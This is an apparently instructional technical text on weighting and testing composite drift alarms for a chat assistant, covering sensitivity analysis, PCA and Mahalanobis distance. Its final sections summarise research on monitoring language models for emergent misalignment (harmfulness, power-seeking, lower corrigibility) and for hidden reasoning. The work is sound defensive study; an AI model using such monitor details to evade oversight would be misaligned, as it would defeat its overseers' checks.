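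Scaling each metric from 0 to 1 adds to the uncertainty because, unlike a z-score, it doesn't account for how much the metric normally varies. Two metrics with the same weight can therefore have very different influence on the index.

The results do not help to judge the weights, since they all come from simulations and contain no evidence about real agents. Across 847 simulated workflows, Rath reports task success of 87% in stable systems and 51% in drifting ones, but he used the index itself to classify the systems. Over 500 interactions, every group fell by 45–46%, so any set of weights would produce almost the same decline. The simulation therefore could not have shown whether 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 are better than four equal weights.

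### Reliability and variance

Another method gives more weight to descriptors that the team can measure reliably. Suppose the operator switches to a cheaper hedging classifier, which doubles the standard deviation of the weekly rate from 2 points to 4. A real rise of 2.4 points then gives a z-score of 0.6 instead of 1.2, while the variance of the z-score's noise stays the same. The best weight for an independent signal is proportional to its expected shift, so the operator should also halve the weight of hedging.

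The benefit is small in this case. If every other signal stays at 1.2, one vote per family gives a composite of 1.78, and halving the weight of hedging raises it to 1.86. To use this method, the team needs repeated measurements or a human-checked sample. It also has to assume how large a real change in each descriptor is likely to be.

A reliable signal is not necessarily a relevant one. The average number of headings per reply may be easy to count and very steady from week to week without being a good indicator of trouble. A classifier that always mistakes polite wording for hedging can also give perfectly repeatable results, so repeating the measurement would not reveal the error.

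Some methods set the weights from how the signals vary in the reference window. They need neither experts nor past incidents, so they are attractive when a team has many descriptors. Every standardised signal has a variance of 1, so only the correlations between signals distinguish one from another.

A method that weights signals by their shared variation would then give the most weight to the largest family of correlated signals. For the assistant, the combination with the greatest variance (the first principal component, explained in a later section) weights the three length signals equally and gives no weight to refusals or hedging. It describes how the assistant normally varies, but a fault may well change something that is usually steady.

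### Weights learned from past incidents

If a team has records of weeks in which the system's quality actually fell, it can fit a regression and use the coefficients as weights. By Dawes's rule of thumb, five descriptors would require 75 to 100 weeks with a known outcome. In the running example, covariance estimates become worth using after only 21 weeks of unlabeled data.

The total number of weeks can also be misleading, because a hundred weeks with three incidents contain only three examples of what the alarm should detect. If two of them were formatting bugs, the regression will favor signals that detect formatting bugs. The records leave out incidents nobody noticed, which are the ones a better alarm would be most useful for.

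A team with too few incidents can create some artificially. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) did this for a model that looks for ten types of finding in chest X-rays. The monitor used information stored with each image, such as the patient's age and the X-ray settings, the model's predicted probabilities, and 128 numbers that a neural network produced to summarise the image's appearance. It compared the distribution of each of these in a moving 30-day window with its distribution in a reference set.

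Soin and colleagues derived the weights in four steps:

1. They calculated each metric over many windows from 2013 and standardised it using its mean and standard deviation.
2. They added difficult cases to the data, such as images that showed a disease but received a low score for it. This was necessary because the model did well in all the ordinary windows, which left little variation in performance to learn from.
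3. For each window they measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it.
4. They calculated the correlation between each metric and AUROC across the windows, and used its absolute value as the weight.

A metric with a correlation of −0.8 would therefore get a weight of 0.8, and one with a correlation of 0.1 would get 0.1.

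To compare these weights with equal ones, the researchers replayed the hospital's images from 2014, replacing those from 1 June onwards with difficult cases at different levels of difficulty. The composite with the derived weights clearly separated the levels and followed the fall in performance, while equal weights left the curves for the different levels close together.

This is some evidence for learned weights, but Soin and colleagues compared the two versions only by looking at curves on a graph. They report no false-alarm rates, detection delays or thresholds for either. The curves could lie closer together only because the composite has a smaller scale, which would not matter if its noise were smaller too. The test also favoured the learned weights, because the researchers had derived them from difficult cases selected in a similar way. For two other kinds of drift, side-view images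 and X-rays of children, they show only the weighted version, so these results don't show whether the weights help with a fault they were not designed for.

The derivation has two further weaknesses. It considers each metric separately and so does nothing about double-counting. If the assistant's five signals each correlated at 0.5 with quality, all five would get the same weight and the length family would still account for 80% of the composite's variance. Chance correlations also become positive weights. A year contains only about twelve separate 30-day windows, and with twelve independent windows a completely irrelevant metric would get an average weight of about 0.24. (A later section covers the successor to this monitor, MMC+.)

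### Detectability and harm

The formula at the start of this section gives more weight to signals that are likely to reveal drift. An operator may instead want to give more weight to behaviours that hurt users. A single set of weights usually cannot do both.

Weighting by harm requires a conversion, because a z-score measures change in standard deviations, and the size of a standard deviation differs between descriptors. Suppose the assistant sends a million replies a week, and the operator considers a wrongful refusal ten times as harmful as a needless hedge. One standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for refusals, or 5,000 replies, and 2 percentage points for hedging, or 20,000 replies. If a needless hedge counts as one unit of harm, one standard deviation represents 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 units for refusals and 20,000 for hedging. Refusals should therefore get 2.5 times the weight of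 hedging, rather than ten times.

If the length family has the same weight as hedging, these weights change what the alarm can detect:

| Readings | One vote per family | Refusals weighted 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| All five signals at 1.2 | 2.13 (p = 0.017) | 1.91 (p = 0.028) |
| Refusal rate at 3, others at 0 | 1.73 (p = 0.04) | 2.61 (p = 0.005) |

The alarm becomes more sensitive to refusals and somewhat less sensitive to broad drift. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a needless hedge, and the operator can't determine that by analyzing the reference window.

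Dawes describes a case in which separating such judgements from technical ones settled a public dispute. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents argued that it would cause worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to defend a particular bullet. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked the experts only to rate each one on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. The equal weights were only partly responsible for this result, since all but eight bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, and any reasonable weights would have selected one of those eight.

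A monitoring team can divide the work in the same way. The people responsible for the assistant decide how serious each kind of change would be, and the analysts work out how well the signals can detect it. The team can then set the alarm's weights based on how detectable each change is, and decide which alarms to investigate first based on how much harm the change would do. If even a small rise in one behaviour would be serious, that behaviour needs its own alarm.

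Soin and colleagues found that the amount of drift does not always match the amount of harm. When they added three X-rays of children for every original image, the composite fell sharply, but the model's accuracy on pneumonia fell much less. They still considered an alarm appropriate, because regulators do not usually clear such models for use on children. A composite weighted only by loss of accuracy might not have triggered one.

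## Testing whether the alarm depends on the weights

Equal weights, one vote per signal family and extra weight for refusals are all defensible ways to weight the assistant's drift signals. If the alarm goes off under all three, the operator doesn't have to decide which is best. If it goes off under only one, the result depends on the choice of weights as well as on the assistant's behaviour. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result depends on choices like these. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed it for composite rankings of countries in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (2005), and most of their approach carries over to alarms.

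### What to vary and what to record

Besides the weights, the operator can change how the signals are scaled (such as by using ranks instead of z-scores), which signals to include, and the rule that combines them. The rule can matter as much as the weights. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, including patents and electricity consumption. With equal weights throughout, South Korea comes fifth when the handbook adds the indicators and sixteenth when it multiplies them.

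For each version, the operator should record whether the alarm goes off, how soon, how often it goes off in stable weeks, and how often it misses real or simulated drift. Comparing only the scores can be misleading, because a change of weights that lowers the score from 1.7 to 1.6 can stop the alarm from going off, even though a larger drop from 3.0 to 2.5 may not affect any decision.

### A new threshold for every weighting

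Suppose the assistant's weights add up to 1. The length family gets a share a, split equally among its three signals, and refusals and hedging split the rest equally. Every signal stood at 1.2 in the week examined, so the composite is 1.2 whatever the value of a. Only its standard deviation in stable weeks changes:

SD = √(0.867a² + 0.5(1 − a)²)

The value 0.867 is the variance of the average of the three length signals, 7.8 / 9. With equal weights, a = 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.626, so a threshold of 1.645 × 0.626 = 1.03 gives false alarms in 5% of stable weeks.

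The operator has to recalibrate the threshold for each weighting, and can do so by standardising the composite. If the operator kept the threshold at 1.03 while varying a, the alarm would go off at every value of a and would seem not to depend on the weights, even though the false-alarm rate would vary from about 3% to 13%.

After this correction, the alarm goes off at a threshold of 1.645 for any share up to about 0.76. At 1.96, which allows false alarms in 2.5% of stable weeks, it goes off only for shares between about 0.16 and 0.57. Equal weights give a score of 1.92, just below that threshold. At 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm stays off whatever the weights, because even the best ones give a score of only 2.13.

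If drift has really shifted every descriptor by 1.2, the power is 50% at a share of 0.57 and 48% at 0.60, so the difference between the two shares matters less than the result at 1.96 suggests. The weights matter much more when the drift affects only some of the descriptors, as the table shows for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Length family's share | Score for the week examined | Power if all five shift by 1.2 | Power if only the length family shifts, by 2 | Power if only refusals shift, by 3 |
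|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 52% | 5% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 2.01 | 64% | 17% | 64% |
| 0.33 | 2.13 | 68% | 32% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 1.92 | 61% | 61% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 48% | 68% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.29 | 36% | 69% | 5% |

Raising the share from 0.2 to 0.6 hardly changes the power to detect broad drift, but it reduces the power to detect a rise in refusals from 64% to 25%. If the rise were permanent and the weekly errors independent, the alarm would take an average of 1.6 weeks to go off at a share of 0.2, four weeks at 0.6, and more than nine at 0.8. An operator who tested only on broad drift would conclude that the weights made little difference.

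### Leaving out signals

A quick test is to drop one signal at a time, recalibrate, and see whether the alarm still goes off. With equal weights, dropping any one of the three length signals raises the week's score from 1.92 to 2.03. Dropping either refusals or hedging lowers it to 1.62, which is below the threshold of 1.645, so the alarm doesn't go off. Dropping the whole length family gives a score of 1.70, and the alarm still goes off. The alarm that week therefore depends more on refusals and hedging than on the length family, even though the length family's effective weight is 80%.

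A more thorough test is to try every possible subset of the signals. Five signals have 31 non-empty subsets, and the alarm goes off in 20 of them at a threshold of 1.645 and in six at 1.96. It never goes off in the seven subsets that contain only length signals. The operator can learn from this that the evidence comes from agreement between families, which is more useful than the count of 20 out of 31. The count treats a single signal the same as a set of four, although nobody would propose running the alarm on hedging alone. The number of subsets roughly doubles with each extra signal and passes a million at 20 signals.

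### Moving the weights

If the operator is fairly confident in the weights, varying them within a limited range, such as 25% either way, is a more realistic test than dropping a signal. The test should vary the weights all at once as well as one at a time. Changing one of the five equal weights at a time by up to 25% keeps the week's score between 1.86 and 1.957, so an alarm set at 1.96 doesn't go off. Changing them all at once gives scores from 1.73 to 2.08, and some of these combinations set it off. With changes of up to 50%, the range widens to 1.55–2.13, so even an alarm set at 1.645 might not go off.

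An operator with no strong opinion about the weights can draw them at random, usually so that every set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 is equally likely. For the week examined, the alarm goes off for roughly 70% of such sets at a threshold of 1.645 and 17% at 1.96. These percentages are not probabilities that the assistant has drifted, and they depend on how the operator draws the weights. With this method, the length family gets 60% of the weight on average because it has three of the five signals. If the operator instead draws random weights for the three families and splits the length family's weight equally among its signals, the percentages rise to about 74% and 22%.

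### Which choice matters most

When several choices are uncertain at once, variance-based sensitivity indices show how much each contributes. Suppose the operator hasn't decided between equal weights and one vote per family, and doubts whether the hedging classifier is good enough to keep. The week's score has four possible values:

| | Hedging kept | Hedging dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.92 | 1.62 |
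| One vote per family | 2.13 | 1.76 |

Let Y be 1 if the alarm goes off at 1.645 and 0 if it doesn't. It goes off in three of the four cases, so the variance of Y is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The first-order index of a choice X is the share of this variance that X explains on its own:

S = Var(average of Y for each option of X) / Var(Y)

Y averages 0.5 with equal weights and 1 with one vote per family. The variance of these two averages is 0.0625, so the first-order index for the weighting is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one third. The index for hedging is also one third. The remaining third comes from the interaction between the two choices, because the alarm is silent only when the operator uses equal weights and drops hedging. A total-effect index adds a choice's interactions to its first-order index, so it is two thirds for each choice here.

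If Y were the score instead, hedging would account for about 77% of the variance and the weighting for 22%, with almost no interaction. An operator who looked only at the score would conclude that the weighting matters much less than hedging, although the two matter equally for the alarm.

In a larger example, the OECD handbook recalculates the technology index thousands of times, varying the scaling, the indicators included, the combination rule, the weighting method and the expert who supplies the weights. Countries move by almost three places on average. The weighting method has a first-order index of only 0.04 but a total effect of 0.33, so a test that varied the weighting alone would have badly understated its importance. The scaling has a total effect of 0.008, so the choice of scaling method matters little. The ranking becomes much more robust when the combination rule is fixed as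 addition.

The indices are easiest to interpret when the choices are independent. Weights that must add up to 1 are not independent, because raising one lowers the others. The handbook's example avoids this problem by picking one of 20 experts at random and using all of that expert's weights.

### Two weight tests on language models

*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) tests a score in most of these ways. The score is meant to show whether a model behaves as if it were reasoning when nobody has asked it to. It combines six features, such as how uncertain the model is about each next token and whether it gives the same answer to a reworded question. A positive score means that the model's behaviour under a neutral prompt is closer to its behaviour when told to reason step by step than when told to answer directly. The researchers scored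 two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 50 school mathematics problems, running each version on two software systems.

In all four cases, the score remained positive and statistically significant whichever feature the researchers left out. Across all 63 subsets of the features, it was positive in 95–98% and significant in 84–91%, or 65–84% after correction for the 63 tests. The researchers also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The score was significant for more than 90% of them in one version of the model and more than 84% in the other. They repeated the significance test for each weighting, which serves the same purpose as recalibrating a threshold.

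The sign of a score is not enough. On a second set of questions, with yes-or-no answers, the score for one version of the model on one system was positive in 89% of the subsets but significant in none.

Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025) had labelled documents, so they could measure errors directly. Their detector, described in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It computes a weighted sum of the probabilities from three components, with weights of about 0.55 for a trained classifier, 0.30 for a test of how the text's likelihood changes when words are altered, and 0.15 for a model of writing style. It flags a text when the sum exceeds 0.5.

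The researchers changed each weight by up to 0.15 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. Accuracy, originally 94.2%, stayed above 93.5%, and AUROC, originally 0.978, stayed above 0.972. The false positive rate on human-written scientific articles, originally 5.8%, stayed below 7%. The researchers don't mention recalibrating the 0.5 cut-off, so some of the change in accuracy and false positives may come from a cut-off that no longer suited the weights. This problem doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

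However, these figures are hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper. Lowering the style model's weight by 0.15 removes the model, and when Kristanto and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell to 92.0% and false positives rose to 8.6%. Perhaps they never lowered the weight by the full 0.15 when they varied the weights. Either way, the detector is less stable at the edge of the range than the reported limits suggest.

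### Why stability can mislead

A result that holds for every choice of weights can still be wrong. Suppose a logging fault drops the shortest conversations from the assistant's weekly sample, and the remaining ones have longer, harder replies with more lists, refusals and hedges. If this raises all five signals to 2, the alarm, with its threshold of 1.645, goes off in all 31 subsets even though the assistant hasn't changed. It would go off with any non-negative weights, because the standard deviation of a weighted sum of z-scores can never exceed the sum of the weights. If the refusal rate really rises to 3 and the other signals stay at 0, the alarm goes off in only eight of the 31 subsets, so this test makes the real change look far less robust than the logging fault.

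Correlation between signals has a similar effect. Any non-negative weights on the three length signals alone give a score between 1.20 and 1.29 for the week examined. The weights hardly matter because the signals contain nearly the same information, including any error they share.

The same thing happens in country rankings. *Rank robustness of composite indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) shows that some comparisons between countries in the Human Development Index hold under any change of weights, while others are fragile. *Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2013) links the number of robust comparisons to how similarly the indicators rank the countries. In the extreme case, an index made of two identical indicators would give the same ranking with any weights, but the second indicator would add no evidence.

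The hidden-reasoning score had a shared error of this kind. The original score was significantly positive in five of eight tests on questions such as "What is 8 × 6?", which need no step-by-step reasoning. Many of the features varied with the length of the reply, so longer replies could look like reasoning. After Singh and colleagues adjusted every feature for length, only one of the eight results was significant, and barely so. The easy questions exposed this error. Changing the weights would have been a poor way to find it because it affected so many of the features.

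A monitoring team needs similar controls. It can run the alarm on weeks when users' questions changed but the assistant did not, or have people check a sample of the transcripts that triggered an alarm. These tests can reveal an error shared by the signals, which no reweighting would reveal.

### Choosing weights after seeing the result

A sensitivity analysis also shows the operator which weights would give the answer they prefer. At a threshold of 1.96, the alarm misses the week's change under the assistant's equal weights, but lowering the length family's share from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the score to 2.05 and sets it off. An operator could easily justify either set of weights, depending on whether they already suspect a problem or would rather not investigate.

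If the operator always picks the length family's share of the weight that gives the highest score that week, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 1.96 rises from 2.5% to about 6%. An operator who could choose any values for all five weights, including negative ones, could push the score above 1.96 in 57% of stable weeks.

Singh and colleagues kept equal weights for a related reason. They had no labels showing which answers involved hidden reasoning, so they could have tuned the weights only to make the score larger. It would have been circular to choose weights that produced the effect and then cite the effect as evidence. A monitoring team reasons in the same circular way if it adjusts the weights until last month's suspected drift stands out, then presents the resulting alarm as confirmation.

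A team with labelled data can legitimately tune the weights if it tests them on different data. Kristanto and colleagues used 5,000 labelled documents to choose weights from a grid of 231 combinations, then measured performance on other documents, including text from models not used to choose the weights. Even so, when they tried learning the weights by logistic regression, the result sometimes overfitted the first set of documents.

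Without labels, the team should write down the weights and the range it considers reasonable before looking at the week's data. If a later analysis suggests better weights, the team can apply them from the following week. If it chooses the length family's share after seeing the data, it must raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.35 to keep false alarms to 2.5% of stable weeks. The week examined would then not set off the alarm, because the highest score any share gives is 2.13.

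## Principal components and the cost to interpretability

An operator can derive the weights from how the signals normally vary instead of choosing them. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the assistant's five overlapping signals with five uncorrelated ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. The Mahalanobis distance then combines these into one measure of how unusual a week is. Both methods account for correlation, and the distance can detect changes that cancel out in an ordinary sum. But the distance is much less sensitive than the sum when the signals shift slightly in the same direction, and investigators have to work harder to find out which behaviour changed.

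### How PCA finds the components

PCA starts by looking for the weighted sum that varies most in stable weeks. Larger weights would always give a larger variance, so PCA requires the squared weights to add up to 1. The solution satisfies

Σw = λw

where Σ is the covariance matrix. The weights w form an eigenvector, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the resulting sum.

For the assistant, the solution gives each length signal a weight of 1/√3 = 0.577 and the other two signals a weight of 0. The covariance of each length signal with the weighted sum is then 0.577 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8), which is 2.6 times the signal's weight, so the eigenvalue is 2.6. PCA next finds the sum with the greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has as many components as signals.

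| Component | What it measures | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length, list items and difficulty rising together | 2.6 | 52% |
| 2 | Refusals | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | Hedging | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | Length minus list items | 0.2 | 4% |
| 5 | Length plus list items, minus twice the difficulty | 0.2 | 4% |

An operator who kept only the first component would have the best one-number summary of the assistant's normal variation, but the assistant could start refusing every request without changing that number.

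*PCA-Driven Adaptive Sensor Triage for Edge AI Inference* (Lade, Jasti and colleagues, 2026) describes the same risk in factories. Its method uses PCA to decide how often to sample each sensor when the network cannot carry all the data. A sensor unrelated to the others can get an importance score of zero, even if it is the only one that would reveal a fault. In the paper's three-sensor example, this happens when the system keeps one component, not two as the paper states, because the independent sensor has the second-largest eigenvalue. To reduce the risk, the method blends the PCA score with each sensor's variance and sets a minimum sampling rate.

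Components with equal eigenvalues are also hard to interpret, because PCA does not define them uniquely. Refusals and hedging both have an eigenvalue of 1, so the sum and the difference of the two would work equally well as components 2 and 3. In real data, small chance differences determine which version the software returns. A chart labelled "component 2" might show refusals in one quarter and a mixture of refusals and hedging in the next, after the team recalculates the baseline. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) notes that component scores change substantially when the structure of the eigenvectors changes.

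With very large datasets, a team may have to reduce the number of dimensions. *CHASM* (2026), a study of methods for detecting changes in data streams, calls this standard practice and applies PCA to inputs such as image pixels before running the methods it compares. An operator with five descriptors can keep all the components.

### Whitening and the Mahalanobis distance

To calculate the Mahalanobis distance for a week, the operator takes three steps:

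1. Calculate the week's score on each component.
2. Divide each score by the square root of its eigenvalue. This is called whitening, and it gives five uncorrelated scores that each have a variance of 1.
3. Square the five scores and add them.

The result is the squared distance, which in matrix form is

D² = zᵀΣ⁻¹z

Hotelling's T-squared is the same calculation with the mean and covariance estimated from data. In *PCA Feature Extraction for Change Detection in Multidimensional Unlabeled Data*, Kuncheva and Faithfull (2014) describe using it to test whether two windows have the same mean, and note that it cannot detect a change in variance alone. If the covariance is known and the signals are jointly normal, D² in stable weeks follows the same chi-squared distribution as the sum of squares of independent signals. For the assistant, this distribution has five degrees of freedom and a mean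 of 5.

In the week when all five signals were at 1.2, the score on the first component was 3 × 1.2 / √3 = 2.08. Dividing by √2.6 gives 1.29, and squaring that gives a contribution of 1.66. Refusals and hedging contribute 1.44 each. The differences between the length signals are all zero, so components 4 and 5 contribute nothing. The total is 4.54, with a p-value of about 0.47. By this measure, the week was slightly less unusual than an average stable week.

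The distance is weak here because, like the sum of squares, it does not account for the signals' shared direction. For any set of readings, D² is the square of the highest standardised score that any weights could produce. For the week examined, the optimal linear weights gave 2.13, whose square is 4.54. An operator who fixed those weights in advance would compare 2.13 with a threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate. Using the distance amounts to choosing the most favourable weights every week, which raises the equivalent threshold to 3.88. If drift shifts every descriptor by 1.2, the distance has 14% power, compared with 34% for the plain sum and 42% for the optimal weights.

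Suppose reply length rises by 1.2, list items fall by 1.2 and nothing else moves. The changes sum to zero, but these two signals normally rise and fall together, so a difference of 2.4 between them is rare. The score on component 4 is 2.4 / √2 = 1.70, and its square is 2.88. Dividing by the eigenvalue of 0.2 gives 14.4, with a p-value of about 0.013.

| Readings | p-value of the sum, with measured covariance | D² | p-value of D² |
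|---|---|---|---|
| All five signals at 1.2 | 0.03 | 4.5 | 0.47 |
| Length family at 2, others at 0 | 0.03 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Refusal rate at 3, others at 0 | 0.17 | 9.0 | 0.11 |
| Length at 1.2, list items at −1.2, others at 0 | 0.50 | 14.4 | 0.013 |
| List items at 3, others at 0 | 0.17 | 31.2 | 0.00001 |

The last row shows the update that turns paragraphs into bullet points without making replies longer. The sum hardly changes, and a largest-signal rule would treat the update like any other reading of 3. The distance marks it as extremely unusual because the assistant has never used so many lists in replies of this length. This is an omnibus distance, meaning it responds to change in any direction. It is useful as a second alarm for unusual combinations of signals, but it would be a poor replacement for a sum designed to detect many small shifts in the worrying direction.

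### Why the smallest components can matter most

Kuncheva and Faithfull argue that a team using PCA to detect change should keep the components with the least variance, not the ones with the most, which people usually keep when summarising data. A shift of a given size is easier to see in a component that normally varies little.

Their argument assumes a "blind" change, meaning one that is unrelated to how the data normally vary. A broken sensor that sends random noise would be an example. They consider two components and a shift that is equally likely to point in any direction. The probability that the larger component is the more sensitive of the two is

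(2/π) × arctan(σ₂/σ₁)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the larger and smaller components. For the assistant's components 1 and 4, these are 1.61 and 0.45, which gives 17%. The smaller component would therefore be more sensitive to 83% of such shifts. Kuncheva and Faithfull also tested PCA on 35 datasets and report an advantage over using the raw data, particularly for data with several classes of similar size.

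But drift in a chat assistant is often not blind. A model that gives more elaborate answers will probably raise length, list items and difficulty together, which is exactly the direction of the first component. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, therefore starts from changes in the original variables. For two variables with correlation ρ whose means shift by μ₁ and μ₂, the smaller component is more sensitive if and only if

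(μ₁ − μ₂)² > μ₁μ₂(4/|ρ| − 2)

The condition always holds if only one mean shifts or if both shift equally in opposite directions, but never if both shift equally in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.8, as between reply length and list items, the larger component is more sensitive whenever both means shift in the same direction and the smaller shift is more than about a fifth of the larger.

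Tveten also covers changes in the variables' variances. The smaller component is more sensitive when one variance increases, and the larger one is usually more sensitive when one variance decreases. If both variances change by the same factor, the two components are equally sensitive.

Tveten also simulated changes in 20 and 100 dimensions to see whether this extends beyond two variables. The smallest components were again the most sensitive on average, but the results varied widely with the correlations and the type of change. Tveten drew the correlations at random, so positive and negative ones were equally common, and a shift of several variables in the same direction would rarely have lined up with the largest component. If a monitoring team defines its signals so that a rise is always the worrying direction, and signals in the same family rise together, the larger components should be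 more sensitive than these averages suggest.

This may help explain why researchers disagree about which components are relevant. According to *Linear-time Detection of Non-linear Changes in Massively High Dimensional Time Series* (2015), Qahtan and colleagues found, in theory and in experiments, that the relevant components are those with large eigenvalues. Their *A PCA-Based Change Detection Framework for Multidimensional Data Streams* also compares a current window with a reference window, so the disagreement isn't about the task. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) concludes that the best components depend on the correlations before the change and on what changes. It proposes selecting components to suit the changes the user expects. An operator who can describe those changes precisely enough to do this could also use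 the description to choose ordinary weights.

### Unstable covariance estimates

The components that make the distance sensitive to broken patterns are also the ones most affected by estimation error. The distance divides by each component's variance, so if a variance of 0.2 is estimated as 0.1 by chance, differences between the length signals count twice as much as they should.

The assistant's D² averages 5 in stable weeks when the covariance matrix is known perfectly. If the operator estimates the means and covariances from 52 stable weeks, D² averages 5.8 in later stable weeks, and with only 12 weeks it averages 11.9. The standard chi-squared threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, 15.09, would therefore produce false alarms in about 3% of stable weeks with 52 weeks of baseline data and 24% with 12. Estimation error affects a plain sum much less. If the operator estimated the sum's mean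 and standard deviation from the same 12 weeks, a nominal 1% threshold would give false alarms in about 2.4% of weeks.

An exact correction exists for jointly normal data, but it makes the alarm less sensitive by raising the 1% threshold from 15.09 to about 19 with 52 baseline weeks, or to more than 60 with 12. Adding descriptors makes the problem worse. With 40 descriptors and 52 baseline weeks, D² would average about 208 in stable weeks instead of 40.

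The operator can stabilise the estimates by shrinking the measured correlations toward zero. Halving the assistant's correlations would raise the two smallest eigenvalues from 0.2 to 0.6. The week in which length and list items moved apart would then score 4.8 instead of 14.4. Shrinking therefore loses much of the sensitivity that was the reason for using the distance, and dropping the smallest components would lose all of it.

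### Seven named traits inside a language model

The running example can show how these methods behave, but not which would work better on a real model. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares named signals with principal components directly. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Repeatedly testing for this during training takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for a warning that needs less, using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

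They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions telling the model to show it and five telling it to do the opposite, and combined each instruction with 30 questions. They took the difference between the model's average activations under the two sets of instructions as the direction for that trait. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint (a saved version of the partly trained model) and measured how far its activations had moved along each direction.

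The main experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each on four datasets to calibrate the monitor, and on three others to test it. The test datasets contained risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations. To label each checkpoint, they asked it 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of the gradable answers were misaligned, and 217 of the 468 test checkpoints met that threshold.

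A statistical model then learned to predict the misalignment rate from the seven measurements. The table compares these inputs with two alternatives, the first principal component of the seven traits and seven components that PCA found in the raw activations without using trait names. A random forest averages many decision trees and can respond to combinations of inputs. Ridge regression uses a weighted sum and keeps the weights small to avoid overfitting.

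| Inputs | Statistical model | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven named traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| First component of the traits | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Seven unnamed components | Random forest | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| Seven named traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| First component of the traits | Ridge regression | 19.4% | 21.1% |
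| Seven unnamed components | Ridge regression | 18.0% | 2.0% |

With a random forest, the named traits did much better than either alternative, but they had to be relevant. Seven unrelated concepts, including verbosity, formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

Ridge regression is the closer comparison for a composite alarm because it also uses a weighted sum. With ridge regression, the named traits were hardly better than their own first principal component, and the unnamed components raised far fewer false alarms while missing about as many dangerous checkpoints. The full profile's advantage in this study therefore came from combining the traits nonlinearly, and it is not evidence that a sum of named signals detects more than a sum of components.

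### Equal scores and different behaviour

The first component explained 78.6% of the variation in the seven traits across the calibration runs. It mostly represented a loss of harmlessness and helpfulness and an increase in power-seeking. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same score on it, about 0.49, even though their seven-trait profiles differed. The one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, below the danger threshold, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time.

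Overlapping measurements can inflate the first component's share, as they do for the assistant's length family. The seven trait directions also overlapped. Harmlessness, for example, pointed partly the same way as the other desirable traits and partly away from power-seeking. Nghiem and colleagues removed this overlap and repeated the PCA. The first component's share fell from 78.6% to 56.9% when they pooled the four models, and ranged from 67% to 98% within single models. The overlap had considerably inflated the pooled figure, but the drift was still mainly in one direction.

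The whitening in this check removed the geometric overlap between the trait directions. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it did not whiten the covariance of the measured drift. Doing so would have made the check useless, because each of the seven components would then have explained 14% of the variance whatever the data looked like.

The researchers also tested whether the monitor responds to any large change. They trained each model once on reckless answers and once on safe answers to the same prompts about extreme sports. In Llama, the safe training caused 72% as much drift as the reckless training, but the models trained on safe answers gave almost no misaligned answers. The random forest missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. An omnibus distance, which measures only the size of a change relative to normal variation, would have had difficulty separating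 dangerous checkpoints from safe ones.

### What the labels contributed

The monitor learned which profiles were dangerous from 624 calibration checkpoints with measured misalignment rates, not from the trait names. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the calibration data and used them for testing. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, two of the four models had no dangerous examples left in the calibration data and a third had only three. The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in those three models, and 68% overall. The lack of dangerous examples is the most obvious cause, but removing data also changes the mix of examples, which may have contributed.

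The trait names were also less informative individually than they seem. A monitor that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as one that used all seven traits. Honesty alone missed only 2.8% of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, but a monitor based on harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness missed 63, including every one in Llama. The traits that mattered most also differed from model to model. The researchers advise treating the seven traits as a joint set of coordinates rather than as separate measures of behaviour. A large change on the honesty axis therefore does not prove that the model has become less honest.

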